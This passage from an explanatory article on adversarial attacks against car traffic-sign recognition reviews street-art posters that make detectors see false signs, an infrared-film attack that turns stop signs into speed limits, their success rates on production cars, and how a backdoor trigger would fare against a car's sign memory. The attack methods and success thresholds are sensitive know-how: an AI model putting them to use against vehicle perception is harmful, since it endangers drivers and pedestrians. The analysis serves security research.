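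The choice of network probably matters less for backdoors, because the attacker trains the network to respond to the trigger. The sensitivity to small changes is a closer parallel, because stamped triggers are also sensitive to them.

### Newer attacks on detectors and production cars

More recent evasion attacks have done much better, mostly by making detectors report signs that aren't there. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like street art but that a detector identifies as a sign. They optimised the posters on YOLOv5, printed them 60 cm wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 m. The attack worked in 83.3% of frames across different signs, angles and lighting.

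The stop sign poster also worked on six detectors that were not used to design it. On a sunny day, with the camera facing the poster, it fooled Faster R-CNN in 100% of frames, DETR in 99%, Mask R-CNN in 98%, YOLOv3 in 94%, YOLOv11 in 81% and YOLOv4 in 64%. At night, the same poster fooled YOLOv5 in 47.8% of frames.

Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past their posters, ten times for each scenario, clearing the car's memory between runs. One car displayed a 5 km/h limit and the other a "children crossing" sign, and the attack succeeded in 97% of runs. This fits the formula for false signs, by which even the night-time rate of 47.8% would give a 96% chance of a false sign with only five independent opportunities. The result covers only two cars, and two members of the team also worked on the tests that produced the 6.67% figure. The outcomes probably differ largely because the goals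 were different, though better patterns must have helped too.

Zimmer and colleagues tested a change closer to the backdoor example, making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. They shone an infrared lamp through a printed film onto the sign and mounted their own camera at the rear-view mirror of a moving car. This was the hardest of their three targeted changes on stored GTSRB pictures, where it succeeded at most 76.4% of the time. With ten patterns made for physical use, it worked in 96.3% of cropped frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h, starting 30 m away. Both physical rates are higher, but the tests used different patterns and picture sizes, so this isn't evidence that stamped scores are too low.

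An attack that succeeds 84.5% of the time would keep a stop sign out of a car's memory only 19% of the time if the car had ten independent chances to recognize the sign. The team didn't test the attack on a production car's own sign recognition system, and it ran its outdoor tests at about 1,000 lux, a small fraction of the light in the rooftop tests.

Researchers still publish attacks on classifiers alone. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put patches around the edges of signs and report success rates of up to 90% on four classifiers, but they did not test detectors or cars.

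### How much of this applies to a backdoor?

The biggest obstacle for the hiding attacks was that their designers did not know the car's model, so they worked on a stand-in and hoped that the car's network had the same weaknesses. A backdoor attacker who has planted a trigger in the car's own model does not have this problem, because the network has learned to respond to that trigger. Some of the 28 failures on the four cars would therefore not be evidence of how a backdoor would perform.

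Planting a backdoor is also difficult, because an attacker who only slips pictures into a dataset doesn't know how the carmaker will filter, crop and distort them before training. Random tilting alone disabled the 15-degree tilt trigger. Even a planted backdoor may stop working if the carmaker later retrains the model on clean data.

Both kinds of attack face the same obstacles in the rest of the car. The detector has to find the marked sign before a separate classifier can respond to the trigger, and the system can store a correct reading from a single frame. Map data is less certain to protect the car. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that read signs by camera, and for 12 of them found no mention of combining the camera with other sources. Manuals may omit such details, but many cars may not check the camera's reading against a map.

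The 6.67% comes from attacks that hid two kinds of sign, at 5 mph, from models the attackers couldn't see, so it isn't an estimate for backdoors. A planted backdoor could do much better. The 97% from the poster tests isn't an estimate for backdoors either, because it comes from false signs, where a car's memory helps the attacker.

The hiding results on a known model are a closer comparison, since that attacker also has the right network. Memory reduced those attacks' success rates from 47% to 87% of frames to between 5% and 45% of approaches. Good physical triggers start from a higher rate, with chipped paint and laser spots fooling classifiers in about 91% to 95% of photographs. If those rates held at each of ten independent chances to recognize a stop sign, the trigger would keep the sign out of memory on roughly 40% to 60% of approaches, before counting any signs the detector missed.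 To succeed on 90% of approaches, it would have to work 99% of the time at every distance, and no published test of a backdoor on real signs has measured that from a moving car.
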